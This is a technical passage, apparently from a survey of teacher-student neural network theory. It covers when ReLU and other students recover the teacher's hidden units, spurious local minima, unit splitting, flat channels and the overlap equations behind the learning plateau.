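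Here is a perfect ReLU student for the same two-unit teacher, $f^*(x)=2\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$:

| Student D | Incoming weights | Readout weight | Boundary | Length × readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | $x_1=0$ | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (−4, 0) | 0.25 | $x_1=0$ | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (0, −1) | −1 | $x_2=0$ | −1 |
| Unit 4 | (2, −1) | 1 | $x_2=2x_1$ | √5 |
| Unit 5 | (−2, 1) | −1 | $x_2=2x_1$ | −√5 |

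The totals are 2 on the first boundary and −1 on the second, as in the teacher, and zero on the third. Both networks also have the same leftover linear part, $x_1-\tfrac12x_2$. For the input (3, 2), only unit 4 is on, and it outputs 4, as the teacher does. For (−1, −3), the teacher outputs 0, and the student outputs 1 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 0.

No unit in student D points in the same direction as a teacher unit. On Gaussian inputs, the best correlations between activations are about 0.86 for teacher unit 1 and 0.38 for teacher unit 2, so a threshold of 0.95 gives a match rate of zero even though the student has zero loss. Scoring by the absolute value of the cosine gives 1 for both teacher units. It's therefore sensible to ignore the sign of the cosine for ReLU students with near-zero loss, and a low correlation score doesn't prove that the student found a different solution.

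### Tian's theorem for ReLU networks

ReLU isn't smooth, so the argument from derivatives at zero doesn't apply. Tian used the kinks instead. His simplest theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and unlimited training inputs that fill an open region. He assumes that no two teacher units share a boundary, that every teacher boundary passes through the region, and that the gradient is zero on every batch of examples. With one output, the reasoning goes as follows:

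1. Take two batches that differ in one example. Both gradients are zero, so swapping that example for another changes nothing. All examples must then contribute the same amount, and that amount can only be zero.
2. For an example $x$ on which student unit $k$ is on, the gradient signal at that unit is its readout weight times the error. Writing $h$ for the activations, this gives
$$a_k\Big(\sum_m a^*_m h^*_m(x)-\sum_l a_l h_l(x)\Big)=0 .$$
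3. Suppose the boundary of teacher unit $m$ crosses the region where unit $k$ is on. Tian then calls unit $k$ an observer of unit $m$. Choose a point on that boundary that lies on no other boundary. Close to this point every other unit is linear, so only units with this boundary can produce a kink there.
4. The sum in step 2 is zero on both sides of the boundary, so it has no kink. If $a_k$ and $a^*_m$ are not zero, at least one student unit must have the same boundary and cancel the teacher unit's kink.

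Step 3 is the claim that ReLU units with different boundaries are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero. An observer is needed because all the gradients could otherwise be zero while a teacher unit remains undiscovered. For example, if a teacher unit switches on at $x_1=-1$ and every student unit is off for $x_1<0$, no student unit receives a gradient from inputs in that region.

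A companion theorem covers student units that share no boundary with the teacher. If no other student unit shares such a unit's boundary, and the unit has an observer with a non-zero readout, its readout weight must be zero. If several student units share the boundary, the products of their readouts and lengths must sum to zero. A network with $C$ outputs needs $C$ observers with linearly independent readout weights, because each observer forces only the component of the leftover readout along its own readout to be zero. Tian concludes that unmatched units contribute nothing, which would explain why pruning them does no harm.

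Both results need a correction for units that face opposite ways. Tian's lemma on independence within a region excludes units that are positive multiples of each other but allows opposite ones, so $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)-z=0$ is a counterexample. Student D has zero gradient on every example, but it matches only the teacher's boundaries, not its directions. Units 4 and 5 satisfy the companion theorem's sum rule, since √5 − √5 = 0, but they contribute the linear function $2x_1-x_2$, so removing them changes the output for (3, 2) from 4 to 0. The statement about boundaries still holds, but unmatched units are safe to remove only if a linear correction replaces them.

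Tian's assumption about gradients is also strong. It rules out spurious local minima where the average gradient is zero because individual errors cancel. With one output, it means that the student already agrees with the teacher wherever a student unit with a non-zero readout is on. Tian's theorem, like that of Şimşek and colleagues, is therefore about students that fit.

### Finite samples and deeper layers

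Tian also proved a version for finite data and small gradients. Suppose that student unit $k$ is on for at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the examples near the boundary of teacher unit $m$. Some student unit then matches the teacher unit to within $\varepsilon$, in both angle and bias, if the number of examples $N$ and the largest gradient signal $g$ satisfy

$$N=O\!\left(\frac{(M+K)^{5/2}\,d^2}{\varepsilon\,\kappa}\right),\qquad g\le\frac{a_k a^*_m}{5\,(M+K)^{3/2}\sqrt d}\;\varepsilon .$$

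The examples must also be spread out so that no thin slab of the input space contains too many, and enough of them must fall near each teacher boundary. The gradient limit is looser for teacher units with large readout weights, which suggests that students match these units earlier in training.

The bound requires augmenting the training set with $2d$ copies of every example, each shifted a tiny distance up or down along one input axis. These copies reveal kinks. If a function is linear around $x$, its values at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$ average to its value at $x$, but a kink at $x$ breaks this rule. Counting the copies, the total number of examples grows as $d^3$. For inputs the size of MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, each example needs 1,568 copies. A teacher can label them all instantly, but a dataset of real photographs has no such source of exact labels. Tian also gives a version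 that needs fewer examples because it shifts them only along the teacher's incoming weights. This reduces $d^2$ to $d$ in the bound but requires knowing the teacher in advance.

This bound requires more examples and a smaller gradient for wider students. Going from 10 student units to 50 with a 10-unit teacher triples $M+K$, which multiplies the required number of examples by about 16 and divides the gradient limit by about 5. A wider student also has more potential observers, so the bound alone doesn't show that wider students need more data in practice.

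For deep networks, Tian's theorem covers only the lowest hidden layer. Units in that layer have flat boundaries and receive the raw input, which is the same for the teacher and the student. In higher layers, the two networks' units receive different inputs, and a unit's boundary in the input space bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a unit below. Even for the lowest layer, depth makes the gradient coefficients vary between regions of the input space. The number of boundaries between these regions, which can grow exponentially with depth, replaces $M+K$ in the sample bound.

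The symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer are relatively well understood, but those of deeper networks are largely uncharacterised, according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026). In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick ran experiments on randomly initialised networks to estimate how often reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries. The probability fell towards 0 with more layers and rose towards 1 with greater width and input dimension. The function doesn't even determine the network's depth. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of two networks that compute the same function, one with a single hidden layer and one with two.

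### Perfect students without the teacher's units

The equations from the derivative argument also show when a perfect fit does not determine the student's units. A linear activation has only one non-zero derivative, at $n=1$, so the linear students described earlier had to match only one vector, $\sum_k a_kw_k$. With several outputs, this vector becomes the product $AW$ of the readout matrix and the incoming weight matrix. Suppose a linear teacher has the hidden units $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the outputs $2x_1$ and $-x_2$. A student with the hidden units $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ can compute the first output as their sum and the second as minus half their difference. Any invertible linear mixture of the teacher's units works equally well, so a perfect fit does not require linear students to specialise.

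A quadratic activation, $\sigma(z)=z^2$, again leaves only one equation, at $n=2$. If every readout weight is $1/K$, the student's output is

$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot x)^2=x^{\top}\!\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kw_k^{\top}\Big)x .$$

The weights affect the output only through the matrix in brackets, which is an average of outer products. For example, a teacher could have incoming weights (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a student could have their sum and difference divided by √2, roughly (1.41, 0.71) and (1.41, −0.71). For the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs ½(4 + 1) = 2.5 and the student outputs ½(4.5 + 0.5) = 2.5, and they agree on every other input too. The teacher's units are at right angles, while the student's are about 53° apart. The student's weights come from a rotation that mixes the teacher's units, and any angle of rotation gives another perfect student. A student with spare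 units can spread the same matrix over all $K$ of its units, with no copies and no idle units.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, describe a "perfect recovery of the teacher network" for quadratic networks when $K\ge M$, but they mean recovery of the matrix and state that they don't expect to retrieve the individual weight vectors. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, use "recovery" in the same way.

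With limited data, a perfect fit may not determine even the teacher's matrix. For students with at least as many units as input dimensions, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimate that, when $M<d$, a perfect fit identifies the matrix only above about $d(M+1)-\tfrac12M(M+1)$ examples, which is 585 for $d=100$ and $M=5$. Below that number, a student can fit every training example perfectly and still compute a different function from the teacher. They proved the threshold for a teacher with one unit, in the limit of large $d$, and reached the general formula by counting constraints.

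According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), recent work on deep networks with polynomial activations finds that when the activation's degree is high enough, a typical network's function determines its units up to order and scale. The freedom to rotate the units is therefore specific to low-degree activations, so results about quadratic students are weak evidence about whether ReLU or tanh students find the teacher's units.

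Even when a student contains every teacher unit, its hidden layer can look quite different from the teacher's, because idle units add activity that never reaches the output. In student C, multiplying the incoming weights of units 4 and 5 by 100 leaves the output unchanged but makes these two units dominate the hidden activity on many inputs. Theiss and colleagues computed how similar a network's hidden activity is for each pair of inputs. They found ReLU networks with identical functions whose tables of similarities were almost uncorrelated, and networks with different functions whose tables were highly correlated. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had established both kinds of mismatch for linear networks. They also found that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom in their hidden activity. Theiss and colleagues likewise prove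 that choosing the solution with the smallest weights can, under certain conditions, single out one pattern of similarities. If training favors robust or small weights, it could therefore narrow the range of hidden activity that a perfect fit allows.

The theorems about zero-loss students don't show that gradient descent will produce one. Şimşek and colleagues' formula gives at least 360 arrangements in which a student of width 5 perfectly matches a 4-unit teacher. Yet when they trained such students from 50 random starts, only a fraction reached a perfect match, whereas students of width 45 did so consistently.

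## Why equal-width students get stuck and what extra units change

A student with as many hidden units as its teacher could copy the teacher perfectly, but gradient descent often leaves it at a spurious local minimum. Most of what is known about these minima comes from one setting, in which inputs are Gaussian, the units are ReLUs without biases, every readout weight is 1, and the teacher is orthonormal (its incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles). Several student units can still share a teacher unit when the readout weights are fixed, because scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive factor has the same effect as scaling its readout weight. For example, two units with incoming weights $0.3w^*$ and $0.7w^*$ add up to one unit with weights $w^*$.

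### Proof that the traps exist

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, gave a computer-assisted proof that equal-width students have spurious local minima for every teacher size from 6 to 20 units. Without a formula for these minima, they ran gradient descent until it stalled, then proved that a true minimum lies very close to that point.

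The proof needs three bounds. At the stalling point, the slope is at most $\epsilon$ and the curvature in every direction is at least $\lambda>0$. Nearby, the third derivative in any direction is at most $B$ in size. Moving a distance $t$ in any direction then changes the loss by at least

$$-\epsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3 .$$

If $\epsilon$ is tiny, this is positive over a range of small distances. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so the sphere contains a local minimum. Safran and Shamir computed the bounds with guaranteed precision to exclude rounding errors. For $M=6$, the sphere has a radius of about $10^{-7}$ and the loss at the minimum is at least 0.025, so the minimum is spurious. The result extends to any larger input dimension. When the dimension is high enough, it also extends to nearly all random teachers,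 because their units are almost orthogonal.

At the minimum for $M=6$, student unit 1 has weights (−0.60, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22) along the six teacher units, and student unit 2 has weights (0.31, 0.99, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05). Student units 3 to 6 follow the same pattern as unit 2, with the 0.99 in positions 3 to 6 respectively. Student units 2 to 6 are therefore each about 18° from a different teacher unit. Student unit 1 points 140° away from teacher unit 1, and no student unit is within 70° of that teacher unit.

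This student still imitates its teacher well, with a mean squared error of about 2.5% of the variance of the teacher's output. But the activations of its five good units correlate with those of their teacher units at only about 0.93, so with Tian's threshold of 0.95 the student matches none of the teacher's six units.

Safran and Shamir also measured how often gradient descent ends at such points, using 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20:

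| Teacher units | Stuck at equal width | Stuck with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

No spurious minima appeared in the experiments for teachers with fewer than 6 units, or for students with two or more extra units. But the values in the last column rise steeply, so a single extra unit probably isn't enough for much larger teachers.

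### How the other units hold a reversed unit in place

The unit pointing 140° away from teacher unit 1 doesn't turn around because the other units have adapted to it. The five good units each lean 0.31 towards teacher unit 1, which more than offsets the reversed unit's −0.60. The six student vectors in the example add up to 0.94 along teacher unit 1 and 1.01 along each of the others, close to the teacher's total of 1 along each. Since a ReLU is $\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$, half of this total gives the linear part of the network's output, so the student's linear part nearly matches the teacher's. If the reversed unit began to turn while the others stayed put, the total along teacher unit 1 would soon exceed the teacher's.

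*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* calls this a compensation mechanism and uses it to sort the minima into families, each with a fixed number $k_1$ of student units that point against the teacher. As $k_1$ grows, the other units have to compensate more, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

The analysis uses the overlap matrix $R$ and the matrix $Q$ of inner products between student units instead of the weights. Both matrices must stop changing at a minimum of the loss, which gives exact equations that don't involve the input dimension. For 17 units, these equations have hundreds of unknowns. They become manageable if all the reversed units share the same overlaps, and all the aligned units do too, because $R$ then contains only six different numbers and $Q$ only five. Each value of $k_1$ for which the equations have a solution gives a definite loss.

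This symmetry is an assumption, but simulations support it well. The final losses of 10,000 runs cluster tightly at the predicted values, and the squared lengths of the trained units fall into two groups whose sizes match the predicted split.

### Why splitting a unit can open a way down

Suppose a student is at a spurious minimum, and replace one of its units, with incoming weights $w$, by two units with weights $w/2$. The output stays the same, and the gradient is still zero. Now move the two halves apart, to $w/2+\varepsilon u$ and $w/2-\varepsilon u$, where $u$ is at right angles to $w$. The output changes by

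$$\sigma\!\left(\tfrac12w\cdot x+\varepsilon u\cdot x\right)+\sigma\!\left(\tfrac12w\cdot x-\varepsilon u\cdot x\right)-\sigma(w\cdot x)=\max\!\left(0,\ \varepsilon|u\cdot x|-\tfrac12|w\cdot x|\right).$$

The right-hand side is a thin ridge along the old unit's boundary, $w\cdot x=0$, and it is zero everywhere else. On the boundary itself, the old unit output nothing, but now one of the two halves is always on. If $r(x)$ is the height of the ridge, the loss changes by

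$$\Delta L=\big\langle (f-f^*)\,r\big\rangle+\tfrac12\big\langle r^2\big\rangle .$$

The height and width of the ridge are both proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the first term scales as $\varepsilon^2$ and the second as $\varepsilon^3$. For small $\varepsilon$, the first term therefore determines whether the loss rises or falls. The loss falls if the student's output along the boundary is too low on average, with each point weighted by $(u\cdot x)^2$, and rises if the output is too high. A single unit can't produce this ridge, because turning it changes its output across the whole region where it is on.

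There are $d-1$ independent choices of $u$ for each unit, and one downhill choice is enough to turn the minimum into a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some small change lowers the loss. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that such a choice exists under these conditions:

- The teacher is orthonormal, which requires $d\ge M$.
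- Before the split, the student has at most $M$ units and is at a minimum that is not global.
- The lengths of the student's incoming weight vectors add up to at most $M$.

At least one unit can then be split, in any proportion, to give a saddle. The condition on lengths guarantees that the student's output is too low along some unit's boundary for at least one $u$. Safran and colleagues couldn't prove that every minimum meets this condition, so they checked numerically. For each equal width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary starting weights and 100 times from very large ones. Every minimum they found met the condition (in the example with $M=6$, the lengths add up to 5.98), and splitting any of its units gave a saddle.

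The theorem shows that adding a unit to an equal-width student by splitting the right one turns its traps into points that training can escape. But a wider student that starts from random weights could still get stuck in traps that have no equal-width counterpart.

### Near a perfect student, the surface gets worse

Adding units makes the loss surface non-convex around the global minima. Safran and colleagues proved that at equal width, the surface at every perfect student curves upwards in every direction, with curvature of at least $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.09$. With even one extra unit, there are points arbitrarily close to a perfect student where the surface curves downwards in some direction.

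The ridge calculation shows how this happens. When two units of a perfect student share one teacher unit, shortening all the student's other units slightly makes the output too low along the shared boundary, so the loss surface curves downwards in the direction that moves the two copies apart.

Proofs that gradient descent converges quickly often rely on a bowl-shaped loss surface, or on a weaker condition that the slope is always steep enough relative to the remaining loss. Safran and colleagues proved that this weaker condition also fails. The surface still rises like a bowl in most directions away from a perfect student. The exceptions are directions in which the copies of each teacher unit shift in ways that cancel out. Extra units therefore help by creating many more solutions and removing traps elsewhere, rather than by improving the surface near the solutions.

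### Counting saddles and solutions

Splitting works on any critical point, meaning any point where the gradient is zero. If a network with $r<M$ units has a critical point, a student with $K$ units has a copy of it for every way of assigning its $K$ units to the $r$ original ones so that each original unit gets at least one. Şimşek and colleagues compared the number of these inherited critical points with the number of arrangements that match the teacher perfectly, under the same conditions on the activation function as in their classification of perfect students. There are more inherited critical points than perfect arrangements when the student has few extra units, and fewer when it has many.

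For a teacher with 10 units, their counting method gives the following numbers if each narrower network has just one critical point, up to the order of its units:

| Student units | Perfect arrangements | Inherited critical arrangements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 99 million | 27 |
| 11 | 240 million | 1.4 billion | 5.8 |
| 12 | 9.1 billion | 19 billion | 2.1 |
| 13 | 259 billion | 244 billion | 0.94 |

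The balance shifts because each unit of a perfect student can copy any of $M$ originals, while a unit in an inherited arrangement can copy one of at most $M-1$. The number of perfect arrangements grows at least as fast as $M^K$ as $K$ increases, and zero groups add more.

The number of critical points in the narrower networks is unknown. If each network has many more than one, the crossover moves to a wider student. The count also leaves out how large a region of starting weights leads to each arrangement. Most inherited critical points are probably saddles, which slow training but don't usually stop it. The count therefore fits the observation that wide students succeed more often, but it can't predict how often.

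### Traps that remain with one or two extra units

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* followed 10,000 random starts at each of three student widths, with a teacher of 17 orthonormal units. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each family:

| Reversed units at the end | $K=17$ | $K=18$ | $K=19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect match) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
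| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit eliminates the family with a single reversed unit. No run ended there, and the analysis found no stable solution to the equations for that family. A separate test supports the idea that the extra unit lets students escape. Students started at an equal-width minimum, with or without added inactive units, and gradient descent continued after a small random shift to all the weights. The equal-width students returned to the minimum, and the wider ones left it.

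Families with two or more reversed units survive at $K=18$. The extra unit in these minima has weight of its own, so they are not just equal-width minima with a spare unit added. Safran and Shamir had already reported an example for a teacher with 8 units and a student with 9. Seven of the student's units lie close to seven teacher units. The other two both point against teacher unit 8, but in clearly different directions, so they can't be two halves of one split unit. The seven closely matched units again lean towards teacher unit 8, and the student's total along it is 0.94. Gradient descent reached this minimum in one of 1,000 runs.

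The exact success rates are less certain than the table suggests. The listed families account for only 81% of the runs at $K=18$. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* also compares training rules, and there plain gradient descent succeeded in 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% of runs at the three widths, the last far below 99.63%. Safran and Shamir's runs did better with one extra unit. Only 21% got stuck at a verified minimum, possibly because they drew the starting weights differently. In all these results, one or two extra units raise the success rate several times over.

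In the same comparison, training the readout weights as well gave success rates of 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48%, so equal-width students still usually get stuck when their readouts can adjust. Forcing the student's weight vectors to stay orthonormal prevents the good units from compensating for the reversed one. But it slowed training so much that those runs didn't settle within 12 million steps, so they don't show whether such students would eventually succeed.

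### A trap that survives any amount of width

Even a very wide student can get trapped. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (October 2026), Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues proved that, for one teacher, students of every width from 3 upwards have a spurious local minimum. The teacher has three units with two-dimensional inputs. Its incoming weights have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°, and its readouts are all 1. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

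They first found a minimum for a student with three units, in much the same way as Safran and Shamir but using exact fractions throughout. Its loss is about 0.004, and no student unit is within 40° of a teacher unit. The ridge calculation then shows which of the student's units can be split without creating a direction in which the loss decreases. In two dimensions, a boundary is a line through the origin and $u$ can only point along it, so one comparison per unit is enough to decide this. The output columns give the sum of the outputs at the two points on the boundary at distance 1 from the origin.

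| Student unit | Direction | Length × readout | Student's output on the boundary | Teacher's output there | Effect of splitting the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320° | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.80 | Loss can fall |
| 2 | 190° | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.58 | Loss can fall |
| 3 | 65° | 0.60 | 2.11 | 2.00 | Loss rises |

Along the boundary of unit 3, the student's output is already too high, so any ridge there increases the error. Unit 3 can therefore be split into any number of units that all point at 65°, and the student stays at a local minimum. If these units drift apart, merging them at their average angle never raises the loss.

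This doesn't contradict the theorem of Safran and colleagues, which requires an orthonormal teacher. Three vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles, so this teacher doesn't qualify. The student does meet the theorem's length condition, since its lengths add up to 2.996, just under 3. The two conclusions are also compatible. Safran and colleagues proved that at least one unit can be split to give a saddle, and Zimmermann and colleagues needed only one unit that can be split without giving one. The network in the table has both kinds of unit. A student with four units is trapped if its extra unit comes from splitting unit 3, but not if it comes from splitting unit 1 or unit 2.

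Such traps also form unusually easily with two-dimensional inputs. With more input dimensions there are more choices of $u$, and the parts of a split unit stay together only if the student's output is too high for every $u$.

The theorem doesn't say how often training ends in the trap. A student with 100 units would need 98 of them to point the same way, which seems an unlikely result of a random start, but the proof gives no rate. Zimmermann and colleagues did prove some limits on what a stuck student can look like:

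- For two-dimensional inputs, if all the student's readouts are positive, its units point in at most $2M$ different directions at any critical point.
- At a local minimum with no negative readouts, every active unit lies in the space spanned by the teacher's incoming weights. A stuck student has therefore learned which input directions matter, though not the teacher's units.
- With three or more input dimensions, a spurious minimum can't contain a unit with a readout of zero, because such a unit could always turn and switch on in a way that lowers the loss.

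They also found a remedy, which is to add a skip connection, a trainable linear term $b\cdot x$ that goes straight from the input to the output. Without it, the loss splits into two parts,

$$L=L_{|\cdot|}+\tfrac18\Big\lVert\sum_k a_kw_k-\sum_m a^*_mw^*_m\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $L_{|\cdot|}$ is the loss of the same two networks with the activation $\tfrac12|z|$ in place of ReLU. The other part is the mismatch between their linear terms. In the trapped student, this mismatch contributes only about 0.0001 to the loss of 0.004. But it ties the units together, because a unit that moves to fix its kink also disturbs the linear term. The skip connection can correct the linear term separately. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that if the teacher's readouts are positive and its units lie in a plane, every local minimum with non-negative readouts is then a perfect fit, as long as $K\ge M$. They conjecture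 that the teacher's units don't have to lie in a plane.

The skip connection can absorb the linear error of any reversed unit, so a student that matches the teacher perfectly is guaranteed to have the teacher's boundaries but not necessarily its units.

### Flat channels that look like minima

Training can also appear to stall where there is no minimum. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels in the loss surface along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. In a channel, the incoming weights of two student units approach the same values while their readout weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative.

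For example, suppose two units have incoming weights $w+0.01\Delta$ and $w-0.01\Delta$, where $\Delta$ has length 1, and readouts of 50 and −49. Their activations almost cancel, and what remains is approximately

$$\sigma(w\cdot x)+0.99\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

The first term is an ordinary unit with a readout of 1. The second, called a gated linear unit, is a linear function that the slope $\sigma'$ switches on and off. No single ordinary unit can compute it. If such a term helps the student, bringing the incoming weights closer together and making the readouts larger improves the approximation, so the best solution may lie infinitely far away in weight space.

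Martinelli and colleagues worked out why these runs look finished. If $\epsilon$ is half the distance between the two sets of incoming weights, the readouts grow as $1/\epsilon$ and the slope along the channel shrinks as $\epsilon^3$, so when the readouts grow tenfold, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller. The curvature across the channel grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ becomes unstable once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so it stalls when $\epsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt\eta$. The student is left with finite weights, a nearly constant loss and a tiny gradient. Even precise gradient-flow solvers on small networks never got $1/\epsilon$ beyond a few hundred.

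Channels run alongside the lines of critical points that come from splitting a unit, but in realistic settings they trap far more runs than those lines do. In small networks with two-dimensional inputs and no biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended at stable points with duplicated units, the kind of trap in Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem. Adding biases removed almost all of these stable points. With biases and softplus units, a substantial share of runs from ordinary random starts still ended in channels, and the share was higher when the target function was rougher. Those runs reached final losses about as low as those at ordinary minima.

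Those targets were mostly a standard test function and random smooth functions, not teachers the student could match exactly, so the measured shares don't carry over directly to teacher-student experiments. In the clearest example, a small experiment, a teacher with two erf units and biases labels the data for a student with two erf units and no biases. The student can't copy the teacher, and its best solution is at the end of a channel.

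Channels can also cause errors in a check for unit matches. The two units in a channel look like duplicates, but merging them changes the student's output. In the example above, merging would leave one unit with a readout of 1 and delete the gated term. Large readouts of opposite sign on two nearly identical units are a sign of a channel, especially if the readouts are still growing late in training.

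## Equations for how units specialise during training

The loss surface determines where training can get stuck, but not which route a student takes or how long that route takes. For students with few hidden units and many inputs, a method from statistical physics predicts both. It replaces the student's thousands of weights with a small table of overlaps between units and gives differential equations for how those overlaps change.

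### From weights to overlaps

The method applies to one-pass stochastic gradient descent, where each update uses one new example. Write $\lambda_k=w_k\cdot x/\sqrt d$ for the weighted sum at student unit $k$ and $\rho_m=w^*_m\cdot x/\sqrt d$ for the sum at teacher unit $m$. The input affects the two outputs only through these $K+M$ sums. If the input's components are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, the sums are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariances determine such a distribution completely, and the covariances are the overlaps:

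$$\langle\lambda_k\lambda_l\rangle=Q_{kl},\qquad \langle\lambda_k\rho_m\rangle=R_{km},\qquad \langle\rho_m\rho_n\rangle=T_{mn}.$$

An average over all $d$-dimensional inputs therefore becomes an average over $K+M$ numbers. The population loss is an average of this kind. For erf units it has a closed form, which Saad and Solla used with every readout at 1:

$$L=\frac1\pi\Big[\sum_{k,l}a_ka_l\arcsin\tfrac{Q_{kl}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{kk})(1+Q_{ll})}}+\sum_{m,n}a^*_ma^*_n\arcsin\tfrac{T_{mn}}{\sqrt{(1+T_{mm})(1+T_{nn})}}-2\sum_{k,m}a_ka^*_m\arcsin\tfrac{R_{km}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{kk})(1+T_{mm})}}\Big].$$

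The next step is to follow the overlaps during training. Let $e$ be the student's output minus the label, which may contain noise with standard deviation $s$. One update changes $w_k$ by $-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,a_k\,e\,\sigma'(\lambda_k)\,x$. Taking the inner product with $w^*_m$ and dividing by $d$ gives the change in $R_{km}$, which is $-\frac{\eta}{d}\,a_k\,e\,\sigma'(\lambda_k)\,\rho_m$. It takes about $d$ such small changes to move an overlap noticeably, and over that many examples the random parts largely average out. With time $t$ measured as the number of examples divided by $d$, this gives, for large $d$,

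$$\frac{dR_{km}}{dt}=-\eta\,a_k\langle e\,\sigma'(\lambda_k)\rho_m\rangle,$$

$$\frac{dQ_{kl}}{dt}=-\eta\,a_k\langle e\,\sigma'(\lambda_k)\lambda_l\rangle-\eta\,a_l\langle e\,\sigma'(\lambda_l)\lambda_k\rangle+\eta^2a_ka_l\langle e^2\sigma'(\lambda_k)\sigma'(\lambda_l)\rangle .$$

The averages on the right-hand side again depend only on the overlaps and readouts, so the equations are closed. Trainable readouts add one similar equation each. There are 25 changing overlaps in place of the student's 3,920 incoming weights when the input dimension is 784, the teacher has 2 units and the student has 5. Label noise appears only in the last term, because the noise averages to zero but its square doesn't.

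The simplest case has one erf unit in each network, both readouts at 1 and $T=1$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi(1+Q)}\left[\frac{1+Q-R^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{R}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right].$$

If the student starts at $R=0$ and $Q=0.25$, the right-hand side is about $0.40\,\eta$, so the student unit starts turning towards the teacher unit straight away. At $R=Q=1$, where the student matches the teacher perfectly, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the overlap stops changing.

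The physicists who derived these equations in the 1990s assumed that the random fluctuations vanish for large $d$. Goldt and colleagues proved it under four conditions:

- The inputs and the label noise are Gaussian and independent from one step to the next.
- The activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded.
- The initial overlaps and readouts are fixed, bounded numbers.
- $K$, $M$, the learning rates and the noise level stay finite as $d$ grows.

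Up to any chosen time $T$, the expected distance between the overlaps in a real run and the solution of the equations is then at most $C(T)/\sqrt d$, where $C(T)$ doesn't depend on $d$. The proof shows that the average change in the overlaps in one update agrees with the equations to within order $d^{-3/2}$, and that the variance of the change is at most of order $d^{-2}$. Over $dT$ updates, the variance adds up to at most order $1/d$, which gives a typical deviation of at most order $1/\sqrt d$. In simulations with 784 inputs, the loss in a single run already follows the predicted curve closely.

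ReLU has a kink and grows without limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The equations still exist for ReLU. In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, Straat and Biehl (2019) found that these equations agreed well with a simulation using 10,000 inputs.

### The plateau and the break in symmetry

With several hidden units, learning usually stalls partway through. Saad and Solla solved the equations for a teacher and student with three erf units each, with orthonormal teacher weight vectors and all readouts fixed at 1. The loss dropped quickly, stayed almost constant for a long time and then fell towards zero.

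On this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. For equal widths and a small learning rate, the values are

$$R_{km}=\frac1{\sqrt{M(2M-1)}},\qquad Q_{kl}=\frac1{2M-1},$$

or 0.26 and 0.2 for $M=3$. Each student unit points along the sum of the three teacher vectors, so the student is effectively one unit repeated three times. Its loss is 0.0203, only 4% of the 0.5 that a network with zero output would have. Yet each student unit's cosine with each teacher unit is just $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. The student is already a fairly good imitation of the teacher's function, and none of its units matches a teacher unit.

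Units with identical overlaps receive identical updates on average, so a perfectly symmetric student would stay on the plateau. But the symmetric state is unstable. Suppose a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit is too large by a small amount $r$, and its overlaps with the others are too small by $r/(M-1)$ each, with a different favoured teacher unit for each student unit. Saad and Solla calculated that $r$ grows by a factor of $e$ in every time interval of length $\tau/\eta$, where

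$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2M}(2M-1)^{1/2}(2M+1)^{3/2}.$$

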